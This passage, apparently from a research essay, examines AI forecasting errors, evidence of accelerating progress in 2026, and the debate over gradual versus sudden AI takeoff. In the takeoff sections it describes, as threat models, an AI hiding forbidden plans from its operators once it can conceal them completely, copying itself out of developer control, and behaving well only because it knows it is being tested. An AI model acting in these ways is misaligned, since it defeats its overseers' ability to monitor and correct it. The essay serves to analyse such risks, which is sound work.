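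The content of posts can be better evidence of a model's capability than their number. If thousands of people share pictures that a model made from ordinary requests, we know the model could make such pictures by then. The ability may have existed for months before that, in a laboratory or a product that few people used.

A lasting rise in attention is better evidence of usefulness than a spike. On Bluesky, posts about Claude increased in early 2026, before either of the two Claude events that Huynh and colleagues had marked, and then stayed at a higher level. Anthropic's revenue growth sped up in the same months, and many programmers were starting to rely on coding agents. The posts could also have come from people arguing about Claude without using it, but a single announcement does not explain a lasting rise that began before the marked events.

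Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded in the AI Security Institute's simulated attack, so the reaction to it would be a good test of whether the public notices a dangerous ability. Huynh and colleagues did not include the model among their seven events, and the later spikes they describe for Claude came from a controversy over military use and the release of Fable 5. Their results therefore don't show how strongly people reacted to Mythos Preview.

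Public attention can also fade while a technology's effects grow. Posts about DeepSeek soon fell to a low level and never recovered, but the kind of cheap, downloadable model that R1 had made famous kept spreading. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models, the closed models of four leading US companies handled 64% of the text in January 2025 and 62% a year later. By July 2026 their share had fallen to 23%. Most of that drop came more than a year after public discussion of R1 had died down.

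## Whose surprise is evidence that a trend has broken?

People's surprise at an AI system is evidence that progress has sped up only if they would have been less likely to be surprised had the old trend continued. Many people who are surprised conclude that progress must have sped up, but those who don't follow AI may well be surprised either way.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision. It is easiest to use with odds:

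odds of a break after the surprise = odds before × P(surprise if there was a break) / P(surprise if there was none)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a trend break is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the public is surprised 90% of the time after a break and 60% of the time otherwise, its surprise is 1.5 times as likely after a break. Seeing that surprise raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, a probability of only about 14%. Now suppose that forecasters wrote down ranges in advance, and that the outcome falls outside them 60% of the time after a break and 10% of the time otherwise. An outcome outside the ranges is 6 times as likely after a break, so seeing one raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. In this example the public is surprised by more of the breaks than the forecasters are, but its surprise is weaker evidence because it is also surprised much more often when there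 is no break.

Forecasters lose this advantage if their ranges are too narrow. If outcomes fall outside those ranges 80% of the time after a break but also 50% of the time without one, a miss raises the probability of a break only to 15%. So a forecaster's record in ordinary years matters as much as the miss.

The number of surprised people matters less than whether they made their mistakes independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a trend has broken, and a forecaster is six times as likely to miss if it has broken as if it hasn't. Two independent misses would raise the probability of a break to 80%. If the second forecaster had copied the first, the two misses would raise it only to 40%, the same as one miss.

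### What different observers know

| Observer | What they usually know | What they usually write down in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Products and news stories | Almost nothing |
| Specialists in the affected field | How hard the task is for people | Occasional remarks |
| AI researchers | Current methods and published results | Survey answers |
| Forecasters | Past trends and how often similar things happen | Probabilities and ranges |
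| Laboratory staff | Models that nobody else has seen | Public predictions, mostly without probabilities |

A mathematician is the best judge of whether a proof is hard, but may not have tried an AI model for a year. Their surprise is good evidence that the model's ability is impressive, but not that it arrived ahead of trend. AI researchers know more about the models, but few of them specialize in studying rates of progress.

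AI lab staff know the most, so their surprise would be the best evidence if they recorded what they expected, but they also have reasons to exaggerate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting world events, underestimated progress the most. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

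What surprised people also matters. The OpenAI employees who bet on ChatGPT's first week misjudged demand, and their mistake is not evidence about the model. Todd found that forecasters had badly underestimated AI's test scores but were right to expect no large effects yet on employment or economic output. Most had expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

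Some forecasts mix the two kinds of question. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes Dan Mayland's forecast of the share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, and Mayland assumed it would double every year, which gives 2.2% for 2027. The median forecast from the institute's expert panel was 7.3%. Mayland thought the experts were giving too little weight to regulation and manufacturing, which could limit the cars' use however well they drove. If the share turns out to be 2%, the experts' forecast will have been too high, but they might still have been right about the technology.

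### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021, computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group had professional forecasters predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks for June 2022. The benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), and two tests of image and video recognition.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
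| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges were accurate and the four outcomes were independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time. The forecasters had expected a MATH score of 52% in 2025, and a score close to that came three years early.

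Low pay might explain the errors, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question. The forecasting website also limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid around $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

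Even so, the miss on MATH does not establish a trend break. The benchmark was new and few models had attempted it, so there was hardly any trend to measure against. Scores on new benchmarks often jump once people start working on them. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The MATH record also came out on the last day that counted, so the forecasts would have looked much more accurate if the deadline had been one day earlier.

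In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI and other possible dangers. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. The organizers later found that, across this question and three on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10% and the experts about 25%.

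Informed forecasters have sometimes been accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

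Months later, a different group's forecasts for the same mathematics test were far too low. Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the panel's experts had expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030, so the result was a shock to this group, though another had expected exactly that.

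### Expecting a trend to slow down

These misses can be explained without a new break in the trend. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or slow to the earlier rate. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two rates, and progress continued at the faster one.

Epoch AI's index can show how such a forecast fails. Its top score had been rising by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 afterwards. A cautious forecaster might have assumed 10, predicting a gain of 15 points over 18 months, with a range from 11 to 19. If the score kept rising at 14 points a year, it would gain 21, which is outside the range even though the trend had not changed.

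Todd had also misread low test scores. In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as one from 10% to 20% (0.71 compared with 0.81), though it looks tiny. Someone who sees that rise and expects 6% next will be surprised by steady progress.

To tell a misjudged trend from a broken one, a researcher can ask people for forecasts and also extend the existing trend line in advance, with a range based on its past scatter. The researcher can later check both against the actual results.

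| | Result was inside the trend line's range | Result was outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the forecasters' range | No sign of a break | Possible break that the forecasters expected |
| Outside the forecasters' range | The forecasters misjudged the trend | Possible break that surprised them |

The researcher has to choose the trend line beforehand, because the choice can decide whether a break appears. In early 2025, a line fitted to many years of data would have been too low, while one fitted only to the newest models would have been about right. The long-run line would have shown a break, but only the one that had already happened in 2024.

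### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The solution seems to be right, according to Todd, but validating it formally could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other long-standing problems. Todd, who had given only a 7% chance of a prize problem being solved by the end of 2027, writes that almost nobody predicted this.

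Several groups had recorded forecasts, although their questions differed.

| Forecasters | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as one of the prize problems | Median of about 2054 |
| Experts on the institute's panel, 2025 | AI solves a prize problem or gives substantial help | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
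| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | 20.5% by 2030 |
| Mayland | The same | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| 17 forecasters on the website Metaculus, June 2026 | AI does it alone and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 |

The AI researchers were wrong by almost three decades. The panel's forecasts are harder to judge, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which its rules don't allow until at least two years after publication. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 mainly for that reason. The institute can't recognize the Navier–Stokes proof before late 2028, so Mayland's forecast will probably score very well even though OpenAI published the proof before the deadline. The experts' 10% suggests that many had not read the rules or did not apply them.

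Forecasters in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) were so uncertain that they gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. If a journal publishes the proof by then, it will also count less against their forecast than the median date suggests.

A few people in the industry did much better. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the start of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a prize problem. The timing was nearly right, although OpenAI published a solution instead. Mayland gave that remark more weight than any other evidence and thought other panelists might not have seen it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also predicted rapid progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd. These successes are hard to score because neither Hassabis nor Schmidt seems to have given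 a probability, and because people remember bold predictions better when they come true.

The record before September is also evidence against a sudden break in mathematical ability. Forecasters were already far behind on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, so their error began well before September. In log-odds, the rise from 2% to 40% during 2025 was a gain of 3.5, and the rise from 40% to 94% in about nine months of 2026 was a gain of 3.2. Progress per month was therefore about a fifth faster in 2026.

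That comparison depends heavily on its starting point. OpenAI announced o3 at the end of 2024 with a score of 24%. Measured from that score, the gain in 2025 was only 0.7, and progress in 2026 was more than five times as fast. This benchmark alone isn't enough to tell whether mathematical ability accelerated.

Todd had also expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. He misjudged how capable a model must be to solve the second kind. Someone could have predicted every FrontierMath score correctly and still have been astonished in September, because a proof of an open problem counts only when it is complete, and nobody knew what benchmark score a model would need before it could produce one. Misjudging that threshold seems the best explanation for much of the surprise. The explanation also requires some error about the pace of progress,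 but not a new trend that began in the autumn.

### The shortened forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026, some of the best-known AI forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier by a year or more. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, now thinks that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means an AI system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Previously, even the member who expected it soonest, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

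The AI Futures Project had earlier revised its forecasts in both directions. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms the best human programmers slipped to 2029, and Eli Lifland's to about 2032, according to FutureSearch, a company that worked on the original forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident, but they changed their minds less than three months later.

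The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the speed-up in Anthropic's models since October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Under the most aggressive version of their own model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

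This is an unusually clear case of events departing from a recorded forecast, but a result that was very unlikely under a model can also mean that the model was wrong. If there was a 10% chance that the model was wrong in a way that made such a speed-up as likely as not, seeing the speed-up would raise that chance to 58%. One of the group's methods keeps only the runs of the model that match METR's estimate, and it gives February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This method assumes that the model was right and that one of its unlikely outcomes occurred. Lifland and colleagues also discuss how the model may have gone wrong, and their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

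There is direct evidence of a trend break at Anthropic that doesn't depend on what anyone expected. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

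The shape of the break is also uncertain. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone, but not against this combination.

nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused the break at all. Progress across the industry is not four times as fast as it once was, because OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to coding agents, which were not good enough then. Anthropic's could therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. If so, a forecaster who understood the first break had some reason to expect the second.

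The opposite view depends on how much faster AI makes researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power and new ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times.

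Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such figures implausible, after at first largely accepting METR's findings. Even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. In the model Tadepalli uses, that would make overall progress about 11% faster, and doubling the growth of computing power for experiments would make it 24% faster. If the two effects multiply, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, which is within the range of METR's alternative analyses but below the interval around its main estimate.

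Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Data from other companies are less dramatic. Naam reports that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario implied.

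The forecasters' surprise adds little to the case that the trend has broken, because it came from METR's report and counting both would count the same evidence twice. If Sentinel was also responding to the report, its revision adds no independent evidence either.

Some of the surprise also came late. The acceleration had begun ten months before the August forecast, and nostalgebraist points out that it is visible in the public Epoch index, without Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the November revisions look like people correcting an earlier failure to update. On this evidence, Anthropic's progress probably broke from its earlier trend in late 2025. The forecasters' change of mind a year later is not evidence of a second break, and it doesn't show what caused the first.

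### Hindsight, and breaks that surprise nobody

In early 2025 there was about a year of data on the faster pace, so Todd's compromise between the old rate and the new one was reasonable, even though it gave the wrong answer. Relying entirely on the new rate would seem wise now only because the faster pace continued; if it had faded, that choice would have looked reckless.

Written records protect against this. In 2021, Steinhardt wrote that a system solving more than half of the MATH problems would be impressive, and that the forecast of such a score by 2025 was surprising. So after the 2022 result, it was clear that Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters. AI researchers in general had no such record, and Steinhardt could only argue that they would probably have done even worse.

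The opposite mistake is to conclude that nothing has changed because forecasters weren't surprised. In the example at the start, 40% of real breaks stay within the forecasters' ranges, so an outcome inside those ranges should lower the probability of a break from 10% to about 5%, not to zero. A lack of surprise is even weaker evidence when the ranges are very wide. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast stretched from before 2030 to August 2045, so mathematical progress could have become several times faster or slower and the outcome would still have fallen within that range.

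People who already expect very fast progress can also miss an acceleration. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as quickly as in AI 2027. A reader who took that scenario as a forecast would have found 2026 slightly slow, even though Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

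## Does smooth capability growth make a gradual takeoff likely?

Measured AI capability has mostly grown without enormous jumps, though its pace has changed at times. Many people therefore expect AI's effects on the world to build up gradually too, which would leave time to notice and fix problems. Whether that follows depends on how improvements in test scores translate into real-world effects.

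### Weaker systems first

Christiano expects a continuous takeoff because a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build, so very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. He argues that the slightly worse version would already transform the world. The essay supports this with a financial argument, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else could have raised half as much, trained a less powerful AI that still transformed the world, and made enormous profits for six months.

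Christiano also proposed counting a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year.

A path can pass this test and still be alarming. Suppose output grows by 6%, 11%, 23% and 48% in four successive years, and then by 110% in the fifth. Output more than doubles over the first four years and again in the fifth, so the path passes, even though annual growth has risen from a nearly ordinary rate to over 100% within five years. If output instead grew by 3% a year until the year it doubled, the path would fail.

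This is easy to miss because of the usual labels. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as AI Impacts summarizes it, calls a takeoff "slow" if it takes decades or centuries and "moderate" if it takes months or years. Christiano's slow takeoff is mostly Bostrom's moderate one. According to a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, Christiano compares it to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took a century, that means one to ten years. Christiano was also less certain than he sometimes appears in the debate, and in 2021 gave about a 30% chance that the test would fail.

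### How a continuous takeoff can take three years

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, is the most detailed attempt to estimate the length of a continuous takeoff. Davidson estimates the time from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can readily automate all of them. People often describe this as a share of jobs rather than tasks. AI can "readily" automate a task if organizations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year.

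The model measures progress in effective computing power, which combines the amount of computation with software quality. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training AI to do 20% of them, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. The estimate changes as the model includes more factors.

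| What the calculation includes | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, at an average of half a factor of ten a year | 8 years |
| More careful treatment of investment and its bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI that helps with research and the wider economy | 5 years |
| Uncertainty about all the inputs (median) | 3 years |

In the last version, a tenth of the simulations took less than about 10 months and another tenth took more than 12 years. Davidson's personal range was wider, from about four months to 20 years.

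Davidson's model assumes that capability improves continuously with research effort, so its results aren't evidence that takeoff will be continuous. It also ignores delays between developing an AI system and deploying it. But it does show that someone can accept all of Christiano's view and still expect AI to go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it within four years.

### Yudkowsky's reply

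Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems come first but denies that their effects must be nearly as large. No company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly under power at all, rather than flying 80% slower than the Flyer. He writes that in hindsight there is always something that changed continuously, but "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways".

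The main example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron causes k new ones on average. If k is 0.999, a single neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k), or 1,000 neutrons, and the reaction dies out. If k is only 0.2% higher, at 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations and keeps growing, even though the physics of each collision is the same.

Steady improvement in an AI's ability to hide its plans could also cause a sudden change in its behavior. An AI that can hide only 95% of a forbidden plan has good reason not to attempt it, because its operators would probably notice the rest. That reason no longer applies once the AI can hide the whole plan.

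Yudkowsky also thinks world output is a poor indicator to watch. AI could design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day without people getting it any sooner, because design no longer takes most of the time. Output might therefore stay on its usual path until an AI no longer needed human institutions. Christiano predicts the opposite, but both predictions are compatible with the same smooth benchmark curve.

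Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Powered flight began abruptly in 1903, but the first scheduled aeroplane service started only in 1914. Bitcoin had no close forerunner of similar size, but hardly anyone used it at first. In both cases, years passed between the technical breakthrough and its large effects. The atomic bomb is the exception, as Christiano had acknowledged.

The two sides also disagree about human evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and broadly similar in layout, yet only humans have been to the moon. Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for engineering, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness and will pick up useful gains as soon as they can. AI Impacts makes the same point and adds that humans may owe their success more to sharing knowledge in groups than to superior individual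 brains. Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution selected for, a small change in design did produce a huge range of new abilities, so such changes are possible. He is right, but that doesn't show how likely AI developers are to find one before weaker systems have changed the economy.

### People who fill the gaps

In a discussion the same year, AI researcher Richard Ngo gave Yudkowsky a general reason to expect few thresholds in AI's impact: "humans will be filling in the gaps of whatever AIs can't do" (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). Our ancestors had no such help, and Ngo argued that human development would have been more gradual if they could have learned culture from another intelligent species.

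A simple model illustrates this smoothing. Suppose every product requires the same set of tasks in fixed proportions. AI does a share s of the tasks almost instantly and at almost no cost, and people divide their time among the rest. Output per person is then 1/(1 − s) times what it was without AI.

| Share of tasks AI does | Output per person |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
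| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | people no longer set a limit |

If AI takes over another 10% of tasks each year, output doubles in the four years when AI's share of tasks rises from 20% to 60%. It first doubles in a single year when that share rises from 80% to 90%. This path passes Christiano's test, as does any steady pace up to 25% of tasks a year. At 25%, output doubles over the first two years and again in the third.

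Davidson's median pace, at which AI takes over about 27% of all tasks each year, is slightly too fast to pass the best-known test of gradualness. At that pace, output first doubles within a year as AI goes from 47% to 73% of tasks, and automation has less than doubled output before then. The result is narrow enough that other sources of growth, which the calculation leaves out, could reverse it. The calculation also leaves out delays in adoption. At a clearly faster pace, though, a takeoff can fail the test even if it is smooth at every point and people do all the tasks AI can't yet do.

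Yudkowsky accepted Ngo's premise but drew a different conclusion. He argued that as long as AI needs people for some steps, it can only improve industries that remain mostly human, so it will have little effect on output until it is powerful enough to bypass the human economy. In the model, this would mean AI stays near the top of the table for a long time and then moves to the bottom row. He and Ngo disagree about how quickly AI moves through the rows in between.

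### When people can no longer fill them

The last row of the table shows one way the smoothing can end. Automating the first 1% of tasks raises output by 1%, but automating the last 1% removes a limit that was holding back the other 99%. By then, AI will also be far better than people at some of those other tasks. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars. By the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when they replace human drivers.

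AI Impacts does not think this makes jumps common, because people rarely have to replace a worker all at once. They can usually start by using a new machine alongside people, though less efficiently. This argument is strongest where mixed teams are useful. A self-driving car that a driver has to watch the whole time saves no labour, so the benefit of removing the driver still comes all at once.

People may also be too slow to fill the gaps even when they know how. The faster the AI is, the more a company gains by taking people out of the process, as the bank did when it stopped reviewing every result. A company whose rivals have already done this may feel forced to do the same. Sumner's translation of Bun, in which agents reviewed one another's code, is an early sign. A human still supervised the process, but one person could not have read half a million lines in 11 days.

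The third case is AI research. If people do part of the research, they slow down the rest. Once AI does all of it, better AI produces more research, which produces better AI. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a rough calculation from Davidson. If 20,000 researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI can do the work, the easy discoveries will be gone, so the calculation assumes a doubling will take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. A company with enough computing power to train such an AI could run about 100 million copies. By simple division, they would finish in two weeks, though Davidson says about a month.

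What happens after that depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of AI research labour, and the next doubling needs m times as much work. Each doubling then takes m/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year and m is 1.6, the next ones take 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on, and the whole series would fit into five years if nothing else slowed progress. If m is 2.4, the later doublings take about 14 months, 17 months and so on, and progress slows down. The dividing line is m = 2, much like k = 1 in a chain reaction.

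Waiting for training runs to finish and for chip factories to be built would also slow progress. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else, so anyone who expects this one to do so needs a specific reason. The philosopher Will MacAskill takes a middle position in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He expects three to five years of progress in one year once AI fully automates AI research, with a 10 to 20% chance of a much larger explosion.

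Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month, or even an hour. Events have favoured Christiano on this point. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right, AI was already speeding up research there by late 2026, while people still did part of the work. Sceptics of that estimate mostly dispute the size of the effect. The mediocre stage has therefore lasted at least months, though we can't infer much from this about how long the next stage will last.

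### Dangerous abilities and the missing piece

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Many reviewers objected that the story depends on a sudden leap. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for runaway self-improvement) summarizes the objection: if AI improved gradually, developers could correct each version as they went along. MacAskill was among the critics who pointed to the gradual progress of language models.

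In early 2026, one reply to MacAskill used the threshold reasoning that people apply to coding agents. It argued that an AI gaining one IQ point a day would still pass fairly quickly from sometimes outwitting people to reliably outwitting them. The relevant abilities include copying itself out of its developer's control, designing viruses, persuading people and doing AI research. All depend on general intelligence, so they might arrive close together. The reply cited Jones's examples of horses and chess programs, and the nine months from Claude 3.7 to Opus 4.5, in which coding agents went from somewhat useful to transformative.

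Chess, horses and coding agents all changed more gradually than the reply implies, so these examples give little support for sudden change. The current speed of AI progress does support the argument, because agents now improve much faster than chess programs did, relative to the gap they have to close.

Requiring several abilities at once makes a danger arrive only somewhat more suddenly. Suppose an attack needs four independent skills, and the log-odds of success at each rise at the same steady rate. The chance that all four work takes about a quarter less time to go from 10% to 90% than the chance for a single skill, though the rise starts later. If three of the skills are already reliable, how suddenly the danger arrives depends only on the fourth.

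Yudkowsky and Soares describe something close to that last case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book. They suggest that AI may lack something humans have always had, such as good long-term memory or the ability to keep learning on the job. This gap would hold back many other abilities, as one weak step can hold back a whole product, and those abilities would all become useful together once a laboratory supplied the missing piece. They say there might be a dozen such pieces, but they don't know which of them matter, or whether any does.

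The idea that a single missing piece could cause a sudden jump in AI capability is hard to test, because its supporters can always say that the decisive piece is still to come. Developers have already added several plausible candidates, including step-by-step reasoning and tool use. Reasoning roughly doubled the pace of improvement on Epoch AI's index, but the models did not separate from earlier ones in the way humans did from other apes. The evidence so far suggests only that an ordinary missing piece changes the pace of progress for years.

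The supplement adds that its authors' main conclusion, that AI surpassing people will be fatal, does not depend on how quickly AI gets there. They think thresholds matter because they leave less time to react. If takeoff is gradual, there is reason to expect more warning, but that does not answer their claim that developers would fail to use it.

### Does slow adoption set a speed limit?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a slow transition for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. People, companies and institutions change slowly, as factories did after electric motors arrived, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic transformation to take decades even if the methods improve fast. They expect regulation and the need for proof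 to slow adoption further in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

Yudkowsky agrees with much of this. He blames slow deployment on cautious companies, regulators and bureaucracy, and notes that even perfect translation software would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place. Slow adoption is a problem for Christiano's test. If organizations need 20 years to absorb each generation of AI, weaker systems will not double world output in four years, however capable they are. Christiano answered that AI of intermediate power would take an intermediate time to deploy.

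The speed limit is much weaker for uses that need hardly any adoption. An attacker, for example, needs only one copy of a model. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network at a median cost of $168, though nobody was defending it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that defenders can use AI too, and that society should strengthen its defences instead of relying on restrictions on models. But the argument that the economy will adopt AI slowly also applies to hospitals and water companies. Slow diffusion increases the danger if attackers adopt AI faster than defenders do.

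AI research is the other large exception. A few thousand employees at one company can change how they work in months, without waiting for farms, courts or hospitals to change. Their progress still depends on chips and electricity, and the results have to be adopted in the usual way before they change most people's lives. But the company could have a far more powerful system long before the effects appeared in economic statistics.

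An AI acting against its owners would not need broad adoption either. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will give AI control over important systems only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a dangerous system would fail early. This is a good argument about careless or erratic systems, but it does not cover a system that behaves well because it knows it is being tested, which is the case Yudkowsky worries about.

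### Do ChatGPT and coding agents favour either side?

Each position rests on a premise that a capability curve cannot supply.

| Position | What has to be true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Weaker AI is very useful, and people adopt it within a few years | Large and fast-growing revenue, but no surge in world output |
| Ngo | AI still needs people for some steps, and they can keep up | True of most office work, less so of the largest coding projects |
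| Yudkowsky | A modest gain lets AI do without people before weaker AI has transformed the economy | Sharp jumps on some tasks, but no sign of that particular threshold |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The uses that matter most need many organizations to change | Slow adoption nationally, with hacking and AI research as exceptions |

ChatGPT shows that use can jump, because it drew far more users than earlier systems that were nearly as capable. This seems to support Yudkowsky, but the jump was in one product's audience, and Christiano's argument is about the world economy. OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was only $28 million, in a world economy of about $100 trillion. ChatGPT therefore doesn't show whether a jump could ever be large compared with the whole economy.

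Coding agents support Christiano's first premise. They became valuable well before AI could do everything, and revenue from them grew in a surge that may be one of several stacked S-curves. AI revenue also allows a rough estimate of the probability of a gradual takeoff. On one reading of the fast-takeoff view, AI revenue will stop somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year before the final leap, with each tenfold step equally likely. OpenAI and Anthropic together have reached a run rate of about $130 billion, which rules out about 69% of that range, measured in tenfold steps. If the two views were equally likely at the start, the gradual one would now have a probability of about 76%.

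A believer in fast takeoff can fairly reply that if the leap will come from a different kind of AI, revenue from chatbots and coding agents is not evidence about it. But if today's AI is irrelevant to the leap, believers in fast takeoff can't cite ChatGPT or coding agents as support either.

One of Yudkowsky's guesses from 2021 is easier to check. Ngo expected AI to become better at scientific research than a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence before it became generally intelligent. Yudkowsky suspected that the methods behind GPT-3 would stall below that level unless they produced real general intelligence. By autumn 2026 AI had solved hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems. Either those systems are not generally intelligent and the guess was wrong, or they are and the economy has carried on much as before, at least for a while. In both cases there is an intermediate stage,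 as Christiano expected, but without the surge in output that he expected and Yudkowsky did not.

### How much warning would a threshold give?

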